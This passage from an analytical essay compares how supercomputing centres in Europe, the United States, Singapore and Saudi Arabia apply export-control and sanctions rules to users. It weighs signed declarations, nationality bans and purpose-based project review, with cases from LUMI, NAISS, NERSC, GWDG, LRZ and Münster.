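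In Europe, the intention to publish results anyway is a poor legal argument for open access, and publishing them may itself be an offence. The case for open access is stronger on other grounds. Most research concerns nothing on the control list, and the Commission notes that a whole publication will rarely meet the threshold for controlled technology. Usually only a small excerpt does, and the person who wrote it is the most likely to find it.

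### What a LUMI user signs

LUMI's general terms and the annex on export restrictions both date from 10 February 2026. LUMI told all users to approve the new terms by 12 April or lose access, instead of following the old practice of treating continued use as consent. If a PI did not approve them, the whole project was put on hold. Much of the annex follows *Export restrictions and sanctions* (2025), which the Finnish centre CSC had already adopted for its own research services.

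Under the annex, a LUMI user affirms that

- neither the use nor the results break export-control or sanctions rules;
- the user is not on a sanctions list and has no commitments that would break the law;
- the user has no affiliation with organisations operating in sanctioned countries, and does not use LUMI in those countries;
- the user will not transfer content or competences to countries under export restrictions or sanctions;
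- the user will follow software vendors' export restrictions and will not get round any of these rules by technical means.

The clause on affiliation is wider than it needs to be. It covers anyone affiliated with an organisation that operates in a sanctioned country, even if the organisation itself is not under sanctions. Read literally, it would exclude an epidemiologist who works for an aid agency with an office in Damascus or Tehran. CSC presumably meant people such as staff of institutions that the EU has listed, but users have to sign the clause as written.

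The duty to publish also conflicts with the ban on transfers. Results include data and software, and people in Iran can read a paper posted online. The law addresses this conflict. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/759* (2026) updated the EU's ban on supplying dual-use goods and technology to Iran, but the technology note to its list of additional banned items still exempts public-domain information and basic scientific research. LUMI's clause has no such exception. The clause makes sense only if CSC meant to prohibit what the law prohibits, and a cautious user might not assume that.

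The PI must also ensure that no project member is on a sanctions list, that someone has vetted each member's identity, and that the membership list is up to date. If a member changes employer, the PI decides whether that person can keep using the machine. This makes some sense, since the PI is likely to hear of the move first, but CSC could miss a member's new post at a listed institute if the PI does not think to check. A PI who moves has to go back to the body that granted the allocation.

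A user who is unsure whether the rules apply can ask that body or the LUMI helpdesk. Under the terms, users and the national bodies that allocate time must report suspected violations to LUMI. LUMI can suspend or close an account without notice if it has a justified reason to suspect a breach. If it suspects that someone is using the service contrary to export restrictions or sanctions, it must report this to the export control unit of the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs under a 2024 law. CSC must also report suspected crimes to the police.

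LUMI may also inform the PI and the body that allocated the time. CSC's earlier terms mentioned the researcher's home organisation instead of the allocator. The change suits a machine with twelve access channels but is a little odd in a system that depends on employers knowing their staff. The annex neither forbids LUMI to tell the employer nor provides for it.

### How the Swedish terms differ

NAISS approved its terms on 27 May 2026, and many of the promises are nearly identical to LUMI's. The PI's duty on sanctions lists is lighter, since the PI only has to take "reasonable steps". This is fairer to a physicist, who has no special means of telling apart two people with the same name. But the NAISS general terms also make the PI responsible for ensuring that every member meets the access requirements and has their identity vetted.

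NAISS also has a more carefully worded affiliation clause, in which users confirm that they have no affiliation with organisations that are themselves subject to sanctions or export restrictions. The epidemiologist at the aid agency could sign this. A researcher with a second post at a university on an American blacklist probably could not, because the suppliers' contracts bring American restrictions into the Swedish terms.

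The biggest practical difference is where users may log in from. LUMI prohibits use from countries under sanctions, while NAISS permits access only from the EU and the friendly countries listed in the dual-use regulation, such as Norway, Japan and the United States. A doctoral student at a conference in São Paulo may therefore check on her jobs at LUMI but not on a NAISS machine. NAISS calls this an operational policy and justifies it by saying that access "may fall under" the dual-use restrictions. That claim is more cautious than SNIC's earlier statement that remote use from outside the EU is an export, but the resulting policy is stricter for the student. SNIC would have sent her to an export-control contact, whereas NAISS bars the login.

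Using a proxy or a private network to appear to be in Sweden does not affect compliance, because the rule concerns the user's physical location. NAISS also states that a forbidden transfer can take place through cloud storage or a shared code repository, and it includes model weights among the things a user may not transfer. If NAISS has authorised scripts or AI agents on a project, the person responsible for them is accountable for everything they do.

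NAISS can respond to a violation with anything from a reprimand to permanent exclusion. It may report suspected violations to the Inspectorate of Strategic Products, the police, the Security Service or authorities in the user's home country. The general terms, however, commit NAISS to reporting all suspected illegal activity to the relevant authorities. NAISS may also tell the user's employer and the body that allocated the time, and may share the information they need for an investigation. A visiting scholar from a country with harsh security laws might worry more about being reported to authorities at home than about losing an account.

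### Conduct, affiliation and location

The NAISS restrictions typically depend on conduct, affiliation and current location "rather than citizenship". This fits European law, under which sanctions apply to named people and organisations, among others, and whether something is an export depends mainly on where it goes. An Iranian citizen employed at Uppsala University and working in Uppsala on protein folding raises no concern under the Swedish criteria, but a Swedish citizen who logs in from Tehran or sends listed software to a company there does.

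Rules about what users do, whom they work for and where they log in from are also more practical than rules about birthplace, because users can obey them but cannot change where they were born. An employer can confirm an affiliation but may know little about where someone lived twenty years ago.

SNIC, by contrast, had warned that restrictions might depend on a user's permanent residence, citizenship or financial interests. Of its four questions, only the one about past residence in Iran did not allow the answer "not sure", and SNIC gave no reason for singling out Iran. However, a "yes" led to a consultation rather than a refusal.

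The question was still a poor way to screen users, because it identified a biographical fact only loosely connected to present risk. An Iranian citizen who had always lived in Malmö could answer "no", and so could a Russian working for a missile manufacturer, but a Swede who had left Tehran as a child could not.

NAISS left out the question about past residence and moved to criteria based on present circumstances while the law on Iran was becoming stricter. Improved relations with Iran therefore cannot explain the omission. In 2021, when SNIC last updated its contact list, the EU had suspended many of its nuclear sanctions on Iran. The EU restored them in September 2025, according to the Council of the European Union, eight months before NAISS adopted its terms.

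Citizenship can still matter, though. NAISS qualifies its position with "typically", and it and LUMI both warn in their general terms that hardware makers, software vendors or funders may limit use by nationality. A user who meets all the Swedish criteria could still be unable to run a particular commercial program.

### Whether a declaration stops anyone

One objection to user declarations is that someone who intends to design a missile will sign a false one, so declarations stop only honest users, who are not the concern. The European Commission gives this worry some support, warning that among many genuine offers of collaboration, some can be made to gain access to dual-use research for purposes other than those stated.

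Honest people may sign incorrectly, too. The Commission admits that deciding whether research involves dual-use items can be very challenging, and a biologist who ticks a box about the "results" of her project may never have seen the control list. She can at least learn from the declaration that the problem exists and whom to ask. This probably helps careless researchers most, such as one who would otherwise have emailed a listed program to a colleague abroad without thinking. But they have to read the terms before they click, and it is unclear how many do.

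Defenders of declarations can argue that a signature helps hold users responsible after a breach, even if it doesn't stop a determined liar. Under both the LUMI and NAISS terms, users remain liable for damage and costs from a breach after their accounts close. A user who has expressly confirmed that he is not on a sanctions list will also struggle to claim that nobody told him it mattered. In the United States, the consequences can be heavier. Mayer Brown warns that as the government adds security conditions to research funding, institutions that fail to meet them face a greater risk of liability under the False Claims Act, a law against false claims for federal money that allows whistleblowers to sue.

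A signed undertaking also makes it easier to remove a user. LUMI can close an account if it has a justified reason to suspect a breach of its terms. It does not have to prove an export offence, which could take prosecutors years. Without agreed terms, a Finnish centre that cut off a researcher selected by another country would find it much harder to defend its decision.

Liability is a good answer for a PI employed by a European university, who can be sued, dismissed or refused further computing time. It is much weaker for a project member who has gone home to a country where a judgment from the District Court of Helsinki can't be enforced. Liability also doesn't undo the damage, because, as the Commission points out, exported technology is almost impossible to recover. By the time a centre closes the account, the sensitive files may already have been transferred.

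Declarations are easiest to defend for the large majority of projects, where the subject is far from anything on a control list and a mistake would do little harm. For work close to a listed item, the threat of liability deters users only if they think they might be caught. NAISS has reserved the right to screen users, affiliations, projects and login locations itself, which suggests that it does not intend to rely on declarations alone.

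## The case for excluding users by nationality

A computing centre can check a user's passport, but it usually cannot tell whether a signed declaration is true. Some centres therefore refuse accounts to all citizens of certain countries. American national laboratories were doing so by 2007, and centres in Singapore and Saudi Arabia have similar rules. Most of their lists do not include China and Russia, which suggests that the centres based them more on the wording of sanctions and export licences than on military rivalry.

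### Why centres check passports

The main advantage of excluding users by nationality is that nobody has to understand the science. Simulations of shock waves in dense matter interest both astronomers and bomb designers, and a reviewer can mistake one use for the other. Pentagon officials told Sanger (1985, *Curb on Campus Computers*) that Soviet scientists had asked American colleagues for supercomputer time to model the atmosphere after a nuclear war. One of the officials, Donald Goldstein, saw an "obvious spillover" between that study and the effects of a nuclear explosion on an American target. A reviewer would have had to decide whether this was climate research or weapons research, whereas a centre with a nationality rule could refuse the request without reading the proposal.

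A fixed rule also leaves little room for argument. A laboratory that wants a gifted researcher has a reason to judge the risk low, and a persistent principal investigator can wear down its staff. In remarks reported by MeriTalk in 2025, Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, complained that the department's orders left "too much flexibility and discretion" to officials and laboratory employees.

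Sometimes the legal condition is about nationality. For example, a foreign centre that received its computer under License Exception APP had to ask users about their citizenship, because knowing where they worked was not enough.

These arguments treat citizenship as a convenient stand-in for another risk. Dabbar argued that citizenship is itself the risk, because Chinese law obliges all Chinese citizens to hand over information to the state on demand. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee also cited Chinese intelligence law in a letter to the Energy Secretary, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). If they are right, even an honest chemist with no military ties is a risk, and checking her employer would not reveal it.

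This is the best answer to the objection that a passport is weak evidence of a person's affiliations. But it applies equally to a Chinese citizen who has lived in Chicago for thirty years. Beijing's leverage over her probably depends more on whether she has family or property in China than on her passport.

### Soviet scientists and American university machines

The first big argument over nationality rules for supercomputers took place in 1985, and both sides made most of the points that people still make today. The State Department's declassified *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985) records that the US government had sought an agreement in 1984 with Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers. The two governments agreed to sell the machines abroad only if the buyer gave no access to citizens of countries restricted by CoCom, the committee through which Western allies coordinated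 their controls on exports to communist states. Japan also applied the restriction at home, and had refused about three dozen visa applications. The United States had no such rule for its own machines, and its negotiators had to promise one.

Meanwhile the National Science Foundation (NSF) was spending $200 million on supercomputer centres at four universities. Its draft contracts barred citizens of China and the Warsaw Pact countries. The universities refused to sign, as Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses* reported in September 1985. NSF then asked them only to follow whatever policy the government eventually adopted. Illinois and Cornell objected to that too, and NSF dropped the requirement for them.

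The State Department's paper set out three options for university and private machines:

- a strict ban, which the government would enforce through visas;
- a ban with exceptions that the government would decide case by case;
- monitored access for harmless projects, with the computing centres doing the monitoring.

The officials argued that the strict ban would give the most protection, spare universities the paperwork and affect few people. They admitted that it would stop harmless science and might provoke new restrictions on American scientists working in those countries. They were unenthusiastic about exceptions, which would weaken the agreement with Japan and burden the centres almost as much as monitoring would. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official who argued hardest for restrictions, also doubted that the government could administer exceptions "in any meaningful way".

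Bryen mainly argued for consistency, telling Sanger that it made no sense to let foreigners use "militarily sensitive machines that we won't export to their home country". The officials also worried about what someone could calculate in a short time, even though a few hours of computing time are worth much less than the machine itself. They noted in their paper that scientists from the restricted countries had already used American supercomputers for hundreds of hours, which some thought was enough for significant military work.

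University scientists found this far-fetched. Time on the machines was scarce and closely watched, and they doubted that Soviet researchers would reveal an important military project by running it in the United States. The State Department's own paper partly supported their view, describing direct weapons work as unlikely if the visitors believed that someone was monitoring their programs. This is a reason to monitor users and weakens the case for a ban.

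John Connolly, who ran NSF's supercomputing office, checked the names of 700 principal investigators to estimate how many people a ban would affect. He found two whom the policy might exclude, both Czech citizens. Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers* quoted him as calling this "at most" a 1 per cent problem and not worth endangering the programme for. The State Department, however, had counted the small number of people affected as an advantage of the ban. Connolly's check covered only project leaders, although students and visiting scholars do much of the computing.

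NSF's director, Erich Bloch, proposed instead that the centres give the government lists of all users and measure each person's computing time, so that anyone who used more than the approved work needed would attract attention. The American Physical Society opposed any restriction on unclassified university machines. By February 1986, however, a Los Angeles Times editorial, *Big Brother Wins Another*, reported that the government had apparently won and that Soviet-bloc scholars would face stringent restrictions.

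The editorial argued that if the government thought a scholar was dangerous, it should refuse him a visa instead of admitting him and making the university keep him out. This was a good argument when most of these scholars were on campus. It is much weaker now, because someone who logs in from abroad never applies for a visa, and the computing centre may be the only body that checks him.

### From "Tier IV" to the present American lists

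By the 2000s, American laboratories had shifted their restrictions from the Soviet bloc to a different group of countries. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California required every user to sign its *Computer Use Policies Form*. Under the October 2007 version, citizens of countries on the Commerce Department's "Computer Tier IV" list could not have accounts. The tiers sorted countries by how freely they could receive American computers, and the fourth tier then consisted of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

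These were the same five nationalities as in the licence exception for exported computers. NERSC's machines were in the United States, though, and in 2009 BIS advised that the EAR did not require providers of remote computing to ask about nationality. NERSC seems to have applied a rule for exported machines to its domestic ones, possibly with sanctions law in mind.

The National Center for Computational Sciences at Oak Ridge used the same approach in 2008, but its "tier 4" list also included Libya. A Libyan physicist could therefore have had an account at the California laboratory but not at Oak Ridge, even though both laboratories were under the same department and used the same name for their lists. Oak Ridge also checked every applicant against lists of restricted parties and asked the principal investigator to verify each member's citizenship.

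The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, has a similar rule today. Foreigners can generally use its supercomputers from the United States or abroad. But under its *Appropriate Use Policy*, last updated in February 2026, NLR refuses citizens of Cuba, Iran, Syria, Sudan and North Korea, as well as anyone located in those countries or in the Crimea region of Ukraine. NLR bases the policy on the sanctions of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). It presents the country list as an addition to OFAC's ban on listed people and companies, so part of the rule seems to be the laboratory's own choice.

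Idaho National Laboratory's (INL) *HPC Appropriate Use Policy* bars citizens of countries "listed on OFAC Website". Referring to the website instead of naming countries should keep the policy up to date, but some sanctions programmes cover a whole country and others only a few officials, and applicants have to guess which kind INL means. INL also allows users to connect only from the country where their employer is located or from the United States.

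### What American law requires

Since 15 April 2025, a federal statute has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from nuclear weapons laboratories. It exempts lawful permanent residents of the United States, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §6222*. The exemption fits poorly with the argument about Chinese intelligence law, because Chinese citizens who become permanent residents keep their Chinese citizenship.

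The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order issued on 31 March, applies the ban to the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories, to weapons factories and to sites that support naval nuclear propulsion. The Secretary of Energy or the head of the nuclear weapons agency can waive the ban for one person at a time, but must certify to Congress that admitting that person is in the interest of national security.

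The ban concerns admission to facilities, so it is unclear whether it applies to a person who only logs in from elsewhere. The order as a whole covers remote access to the department's technology. Livermore separately requires principal investigators to report the names and citizenship of foreign users of its computers and to submit a computer security plan, according to LLNL's *Policies and Procedures*.

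At the department's other laboratories, nationality determines how much checking a person faces. Berkeley Lab's *Countries of Risk* lists the four countries and Belarus as the ones the department considers most sensitive. Before any of their citizens gets access, the laboratory must obtain an "indices check", a search of intelligence and FBI records for signs of crime or espionage. The department recommends applying 45 days ahead. Approval lasts at most two years, but up to four for people from countries not on its sensitive list.

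Iranians and North Koreans who are not permanent residents also need approval from the Secretary of Energy or one of a few senior deputies, because their governments are on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism.

A citizen of any of the five countries who wants access to restricted technology normally needs an under secretary's approval, and the laboratory must explain how the access benefits the United States. But the department exempts research done under a user agreement at many of its user facilities (laboratories open to outside scientists), including the public supercomputers at NERSC and Oak Ridge. A Chinese doctoral student can therefore get an account there after a background check, without anyone in Washington having to weigh the benefits of her project.

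Some members of Congress want to replace these checks with a ban at every national laboratory. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported on a 2024 Senate proposal that included a count of more than 8,000 Chinese and Russian citizens among roughly 40,000 foreign users in fiscal year 2023. Congress did not adopt the proposal. The Biden administration had objected even to the narrower ban at weapons sites, arguing that the department already screened visitors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024).

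The GATE Act revives the idea. Kredo (2026), in *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs*, reported in August that the bill would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all the laboratories. The *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) defines one affected group as people who seek access to a laboratory's "premises, information, or technology" for more than 30 days in a row. That wording could easily include someone who logs in to a supercomputer from home.

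### Singapore and Saudi Arabia

Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre (NSCC) excludes more nationalities than any other centre compared here. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) excludes citizens of fifteen countries: Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Iran, Iraq, Ivory Coast, Lebanon, Liberia, Libya, North Korea, Somalia, Sudan and Syria. People with a legitimate need can ask for an exception, which NSCC must grant explicitly before they use the machine. NSCC applies the same procedure to people and organisations on the US Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose good faith American officials could not confirm.

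King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia lists the countries whose users it accepts. Its supercomputer, Shaheen III, is subject to American export controls and licence conditions. KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) therefore copy the American computer tiers and open the machine to organisations and nationals of countries in Tiers 1 and 3. Tier 3 includes China and Russia, but neither tier includes Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. A separate clause covers the university's own authorised staff and students and does not mention nationality, although the export licence applies to them too.

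| Centre or rule | Date | Excluded citizens | Position of China and Russia | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC | 2007 | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Not on the list | Case-by-case review for stateless people |
| National Center for Computational Sciences, Oak Ridge | 2008 | The same five and Libya | Not on the list | None listed |
| NSCC, Singapore | 2021 | Fifteen countries, including Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria | Not on the list | NSCC's prior approval |
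| KAUST, Saudi Arabia | 2024 | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria | Admissible | Organisations named in the US export licence |
| NLR, Colorado | 2026 | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Not on the list | None listed |
| US weapons laboratories, under the Department of Energy order | 2026 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Both excluded | Waiver certified to Congress; permanent residents exempt by statute |

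Only Iran and North Korea appear in every row. The lists differ because the centres took them from laws with different purposes. NERSC, Oak Ridge and KAUST used American rules on exporting computers, and NLR cites financial sanctions. Congress chose the countries for the weapons laboratories because it feared espionage. NSCC does not explain its choice, but its list looks like countries under United Nations arms embargoes plus a few others. If so, it was already out of date in 2021, because the UN had lifted its embargoes on Ivory Coast and Liberia in 2016 and on Eritrea in 2018.

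The difference between Singapore and Saudi Arabia is especially hard to justify on security grounds. KAUST's rules admit citizens of eleven of the fifteen countries on Singapore's list. Six of those eleven, including Somalia and Eritrea, are in Tier 1 with Germany and Japan. An arms embargo is meant to keep weapons out of a civil war, and it is not obvious why it should prevent a Liberian student from simulating proteins.

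Centres also tend to keep using old lists. By October 2024, the American export list that KAUST copied had Sudan in Tier 3, but NLR still excluded Sudanese citizens in 2026. A nationality list needs little work once a centre has written it, so staff have little reason to review it.

### Whom the lists miss and whom they catch

A nationality list does not stop a British engineer who works for a missile institute in Iran. To identify him, a centre needs criteria like those of NAISS, which cover employer and location. A list also does not stop an eligible user from running a calculation for someone else. NERSC tried to prevent this by prohibiting any work on behalf of citizens of the Tier IV countries, but it had to rely on users to obey, so the rule had the same weakness as a signed declaration.

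The lists also cover people with little connection to the government in question. NERSC counted permanent residents of the United States as foreign nationals, so an Iranian who had lived in California since childhood could not have an account. For people with several nationalities, the Department of Energy applies the rules for the most restricted country, unless one of the nationalities is American. A researcher with French and Iranian passports therefore counts as Iranian, while one with American and Iranian passports is exempt from the order. People can inherit a citizenship from a parent without ever visiting the country, and some governments make it very difficult to give up.

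Refugees are the hardest cases. Singapore's list includes Afghanistan, Eritrea, Somalia and Syria, which many people have fled. Excluding users by nationality treats a physicist who left Syria because she refused to work for its army the same as a colleague who stayed and did that work.

Defenders can reply that exceptions exist for people like her. NSCC can approve an individual request, and even the American ban at weapons laboratories allows waivers. Exceptions make the rule fairer but give up some of its advantages, because someone has to read her application, judge whether her need is legitimate and perhaps understand her research, and a persistent PI can once again argue the case. American officials warned in 1985 that exceptions would bring back most of the administrative work.

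The nationality rule reduces the number of applicants, but it saves less effort than its defenders suggest because the centres' staff still have to review the remaining applicants' projects. Oak Ridge examined each project for export-control concerns. KAUST and NSCC ban military uses, and KAUST also restricts Shaheen III to a list of research fields and asks for a progress report at least every three months.

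Excluding users by nationality is easier to defend when the list of countries is short. Excluding citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria affects relatively few users and may keep a centre from breaking sanctions law or losing its export licence. A small centre with no export-control specialist could reasonably decide that a few unfair refusals are better than an expensive mistake. The case is much weaker if the list includes China. Chinese and Russian citizens made up about a fifth of the foreign users counted in the 2024 Senate proposal, so adding their countries would change who does the science at American laboratories.

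### Discrimination law in Europe

European centres have less freedom to use nationality lists, because human-rights law requires public bodies to justify treating people differently because of their nationality. For example, a 2006 UN Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear programme included a provision on preventing specialised training of Iranian nationals in sensitive subjects. The Dutch government responded by barring Iranian citizens, including students and researchers, from certain nuclear sites and university courses. A group of those affected sued the state and won in the lower courts. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the decision in December 2012 because the government had not given an adequate reason for singling out Iranians as a group.

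The case suggests that a blanket ban on Iranian users at a European supercomputer would be legally risky. The Dutch government lost even though it could cite a UN resolution that mentioned Iranian nationals and the subjects concerned were closely connected with nuclear technology. A computing centre that excluded Iranians from all projects, however harmless, would have a weaker justification. However, the Dutch court was judging a government regulation on education. A centre could argue that its supplier's export licence left it no choice, and it is uncertain how a court would treat that defence.

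Using nationality to decide who needs a closer check, as the US Department of Energy does at its user facilities, would probably be easier to defend than a ban, because the applicant at least has a chance to show that she is harmless. But a slow check can also put her at a disadvantage. The 45 days that the department recommends is more than twice as long as EuroHPC takes to decide on Benchmark Access.

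## The case for judging each project by its purpose

A nationality rule treats an Iranian who studies proteins the same as an Iranian who studies missile flight. A computing centre can instead look first at what a project is for, and examine the people only if the work could help a weapons programme. Several German centres use a version of this approach, although most still ask about nationality or residence.

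### Why the work matters more than the passport

German centres treat access to a supercomputer as possible technical assistance, which needs a licence only if it has a link to certain uses. BAFA's *Handbuch Exportkontrolle und Academia* (2022), the licensing office's handbook for universities, lists four:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them;
- military end uses, for example in a country under an arms embargo;
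- civil nuclear plants in nine countries, among them Iran, Pakistan, Israel and Jordan;
- certain equipment for intercepting communications.

A project on protein folding has no connection with any of these, whoever works on it.

These rules also depend more on residence than on citizenship, because a "foreigner" is mainly someone who lives outside Germany. BAFA gives the example of an Indian citizen who came to Germany as a student in 2015 and now wants a job at a university institute. He counts as a resident unless his right to stay is limited to five years. An Iranian citizen who has settled in Munich would presumably also count as a resident, although sanctions on Iran could still restrict what a centre may give her.

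According to BAFA's *Exportkontrolle und Academia* (2025), a shorter guide for researchers, the office in principle refuses a licence only when the goods, the recipient and the end use are all critical. A centre that turns away every Iranian is therefore much stricter than the licensing authority.

The best-known case of misuse also supports reviewing the work itself. Abdul Qadeer Khan trained at European universities and became the "father" of Pakistan's atomic bomb. According to BAFA, he said he passed his knowledge on to North Korea, Iran and Libya. The nationality lists in Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the American laboratories do not exclude Pakistanis, so they would not have stopped him. A review of his subject would have had a better chance, if the reviewer had understood what it could be used for.

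In *Supercomputer und Exportkontrolle*, an undated brochure for users of shared machines, the German research ministry advised that the specific use of the computer, and its possible relevance to weapons, was decisive. Hoeren (2012) turned this into a two-step test in *Exportkontrollrecht und der Zugang zu Hochleistungsrechnern*. The centre first compares the project with the current restrictions, and can stop there if the project does not touch a restricted subject. If the centre cannot rule out a connection, it asks BAFA, and it examines the individual members only once it knows that a connection exists.

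Hoeren, a law professor in Münster, applied the test to an Iranian geophysicist who studied methods of extracting oil and gas. Under the EU's Iran sanctions as Hoeren described them, the centre had to refuse the geophysicist an account if his project involved listed key technology for that industry. It could presumably have given him an account to study earthquakes. Hoeren was stricter about people who log in from abroad, and thought any doubt about a civilian purpose should count against them because no German authority had vetted them for a visa.

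A project's harmless purpose can justify giving its team processor time, but exporting a listed item requires a licence even for civilian use. The team would still need one to send a listed program to Tehran, for example.

### GWDG's decision rule

GWDG, the computing centre in Göttingen, has made purpose part of a fixed procedure, which it planned to introduce in stages during 2025. Each user selects a home country in the centre's project portal, which records the user's citizenship. The PI then puts every current and planned project into one of three classes:

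- **Civil:** the results have exclusively civilian applications.
- **Dual-use:** third parties could directly misuse the results to cause significant harm, for example to life, health, property or the environment.
- **Military:** the results relate specifically to weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems or other arms.

The class and the home country together determine who gets access.

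| Project class | Member from a country without an embargo | Member from an embargoed country | PI from an embargoed country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | Full access | Limited access | Restricted access for the whole project; BAFA's consent for a larger quota |
| Dual-use | Full access | Refusal, unless the PI submits BAFA's consent | Access only with BAFA's consent |
| Military | Full access | Refusal | Access only with BAFA's consent |

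The PI has to obtain BAFA's consent and submit it. For technical assistance, BAFA recommends a formal licence application with the usual documents, and the research ministry's brochure advised applicants to include detailed project documentation. If BAFA decides that the assistance needs a licence, it says so in the same letter that grants or refuses it. Someone who has notified BAFA of a sensitive use must not provide the assistance before the decision arrives.

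GWDG classifies the work, but its rule starts with the user's country. Under this table, a Danish engineer could join a project in the military class without further checks. The table is not GWDG's only safeguard, since GWDG separately warns that military use may be illegal or need a licence. But Hoeren's test starts with the project, so it would be more likely to catch a dangerous project with no members from embargoed countries.

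When the PI comes from an embargoed country, GWDG restricts the entire project, so German and Danish members lose full access too. This is probably because a PI chooses the members, sets the direction of the work and sees all the results. Yet an Iranian PI could lead a military project with BAFA's consent, while an Iranian member cannot join one at all. BAFA seems unlikely to consent, but it is hard to see why a PI should have an option that a member lacks.

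GWDG takes its list of embargoed countries from the EU's online sanctions map. The map covers all EU sanctions, including some that target only particular people or organisations, so a user may not be able to tell whether her country counts as embargoed. FAU in Erlangen avoids this problem by naming nine "critical" citizenships: China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Sudan, Syria, Afghanistan, North Korea and Myanmar.

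### Three cases

Suppose an Iranian doctoral student in Göttingen joins a German professor's project on protein folding. The professor classifies the project as civil, and the student gets an account with limited computing access, though GWDG's rule gives no figure for the limit. She is better off than at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, which would refuse her, but worse off than a Danish student in the same project. The limit reduces the damage if the professor misclassified the project, but otherwise it only slows down her research.

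In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Einhaltung der deutschen Ausfuhrkontrollbestimmungen* (2024), a declaration for supercomputer users, project leaders confirm that no member is a citizen of a country under export restrictions, unless BAFA, Germany's export control office, has granted an exemption. A student from such a country would find it harder to get an account there. Her professor would have to ask BAFA for an exemption even if she were studying protein folding, for which German law probably requires no licence.

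Suppose the same student wants to join a project on hypersonic flow, the movement of air at more than five times the speed of sound. The research applies both to spacecraft returning to Earth and to missiles. The professor can hardly call the project civil, because its applications are not exclusively civilian. If he classes it as dual-use, GWDG refuses her unless he obtains BAFA's consent. If he classes it as military, she cannot join at all.

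BAFA would probably be cautious, because the application involves Iran and a subject close to missile technology. But the rules on technical assistance exempt knowledge that is part of basic scientific research. A study of how heat spreads through a thin layer of air might qualify, while a study of a particular vehicle's shape almost certainly would not. The student's chances therefore depend on details that GWDG's three classes do not include.

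In the third case, an Iranian professor at a German university leads a civil project on proteins and asks for a larger quota. She can run the project with restrictions, but she needs BAFA's consent for the extra computing time. A larger quota doesn't change the project's civil purpose, though GWDG may have reasoned that a mistake about the purpose does more harm when a project has more computing power. A German colleague with an identical project could get the same quota without asking BAFA, so for this professor GWDG's rule works much like a nationality rule.

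### What users declare in Munich and Münster

The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, known as LRZ, relies more heavily on purpose. Project leaders sign LRZ's *Declaration of Compliance with German Export Control Regulation*, in which they promise not to misuse the computers, especially for research on

- nuclear, biological or chemical weapons;
- missiles and unmanned aircraft;
- weapons, ammunition or armaments in general;
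- the construction or operation of nuclear facilities;
- equipment for intercepting communications;
- goods for capital punishment, torture or other cruel treatment.

If a member is a national of a country under an arms embargo, the leader also certifies that the results have no connection with military use. Once the leader has done so, the declaration does not limit that member to less computing time than the others. As far as this form is concerned, the Iranian student could therefore work on proteins in Munich on the same terms as her colleagues.

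End users make a similar promise in LRZ's *Compliance with German Export-Control Regulations*. They confirm either that they are not citizens of a country under an arms embargo or that the results are not associated with military use. They also declare that they have read the whole EU dual-use regulation, including its amendments and annexes. Few biologists are likely to have read the control list in those annexes.

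Read literally, LRZ's ban on unmanned aircraft covers even a drone that photographs crops. BAFA takes a narrower approach in one of its few examples about supercomputers. In it, a researcher gives computing time to a foreign company, which can log in from abroad and wants to simulate the flight of an unmanned aircraft it is developing. BAFA tells the researcher to consult the university's export-control office, which could find out what the aircraft is for.

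The University of Münster considers a project's purpose along with the applicant's past, funding and partners. Applicants confirm in its *Declaration of Compliance with National and International Export Control Regulations* that their work has no direct or indirect connection with weapons of mass destruction, military goods, civilian nuclear facilities or digital surveillance. They also rule out "any potential (even if unintended) military end use". Few engineers could honestly confirm this last point, because armies also use weather forecasts, batteries and better welds.

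Applicants also confirm that they have not lived in Iran, North Korea or Russia during the past five years and receive no support from those countries. This is fairer than SNIC's old question, which asked whether a user had ever resided in Iran, because someone who left Tehran as a child can sign. A doctoral student who arrived from Iran two years ago still has to contact the university's export-control office, which reviews her intended use individually, even if she works on proteins. Münster's form therefore sends harmless projects to review because of where the applicant has lived, but it does not refuse them automatically.

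Münster has a separate rule for China. Researchers must report certain collaborations with Chinese partners in advance, and the export-control office must approve them. The rule applies to goods or technologies in Categories 3 to 5 of the US Commerce Control List, which cover electronics and semiconductors, computers, and telecommunications and information security. The university probably uses an American list because its hardware comes with American conditions. The German research ministry's brochure had already warned that these conditions are much more restrictive than German law.

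The rule's scope is uncertain. Münster describes Category 4 as including high-performance computing, which could mean that any joint project with a Chinese partner would need approval if it used the supercomputer, even a study of proteins. More likely, the university means research about the technology itself. Either way, it reviews the work when a partner is Chinese, whereas American weapons laboratories would generally refuse a Chinese citizen without reviewing the work.

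FAU in Erlangen has also distinguished between a researcher's nationality and a project's partners. In late 2024, it told applicants that projects with Russian partners could not use computing time from NHR, a German network of university supercomputing centres, even if the applicant was German. Russian citizens employed at German universities could still use the machines unless specific sanctions applied to them.

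### Internal compliance programmes

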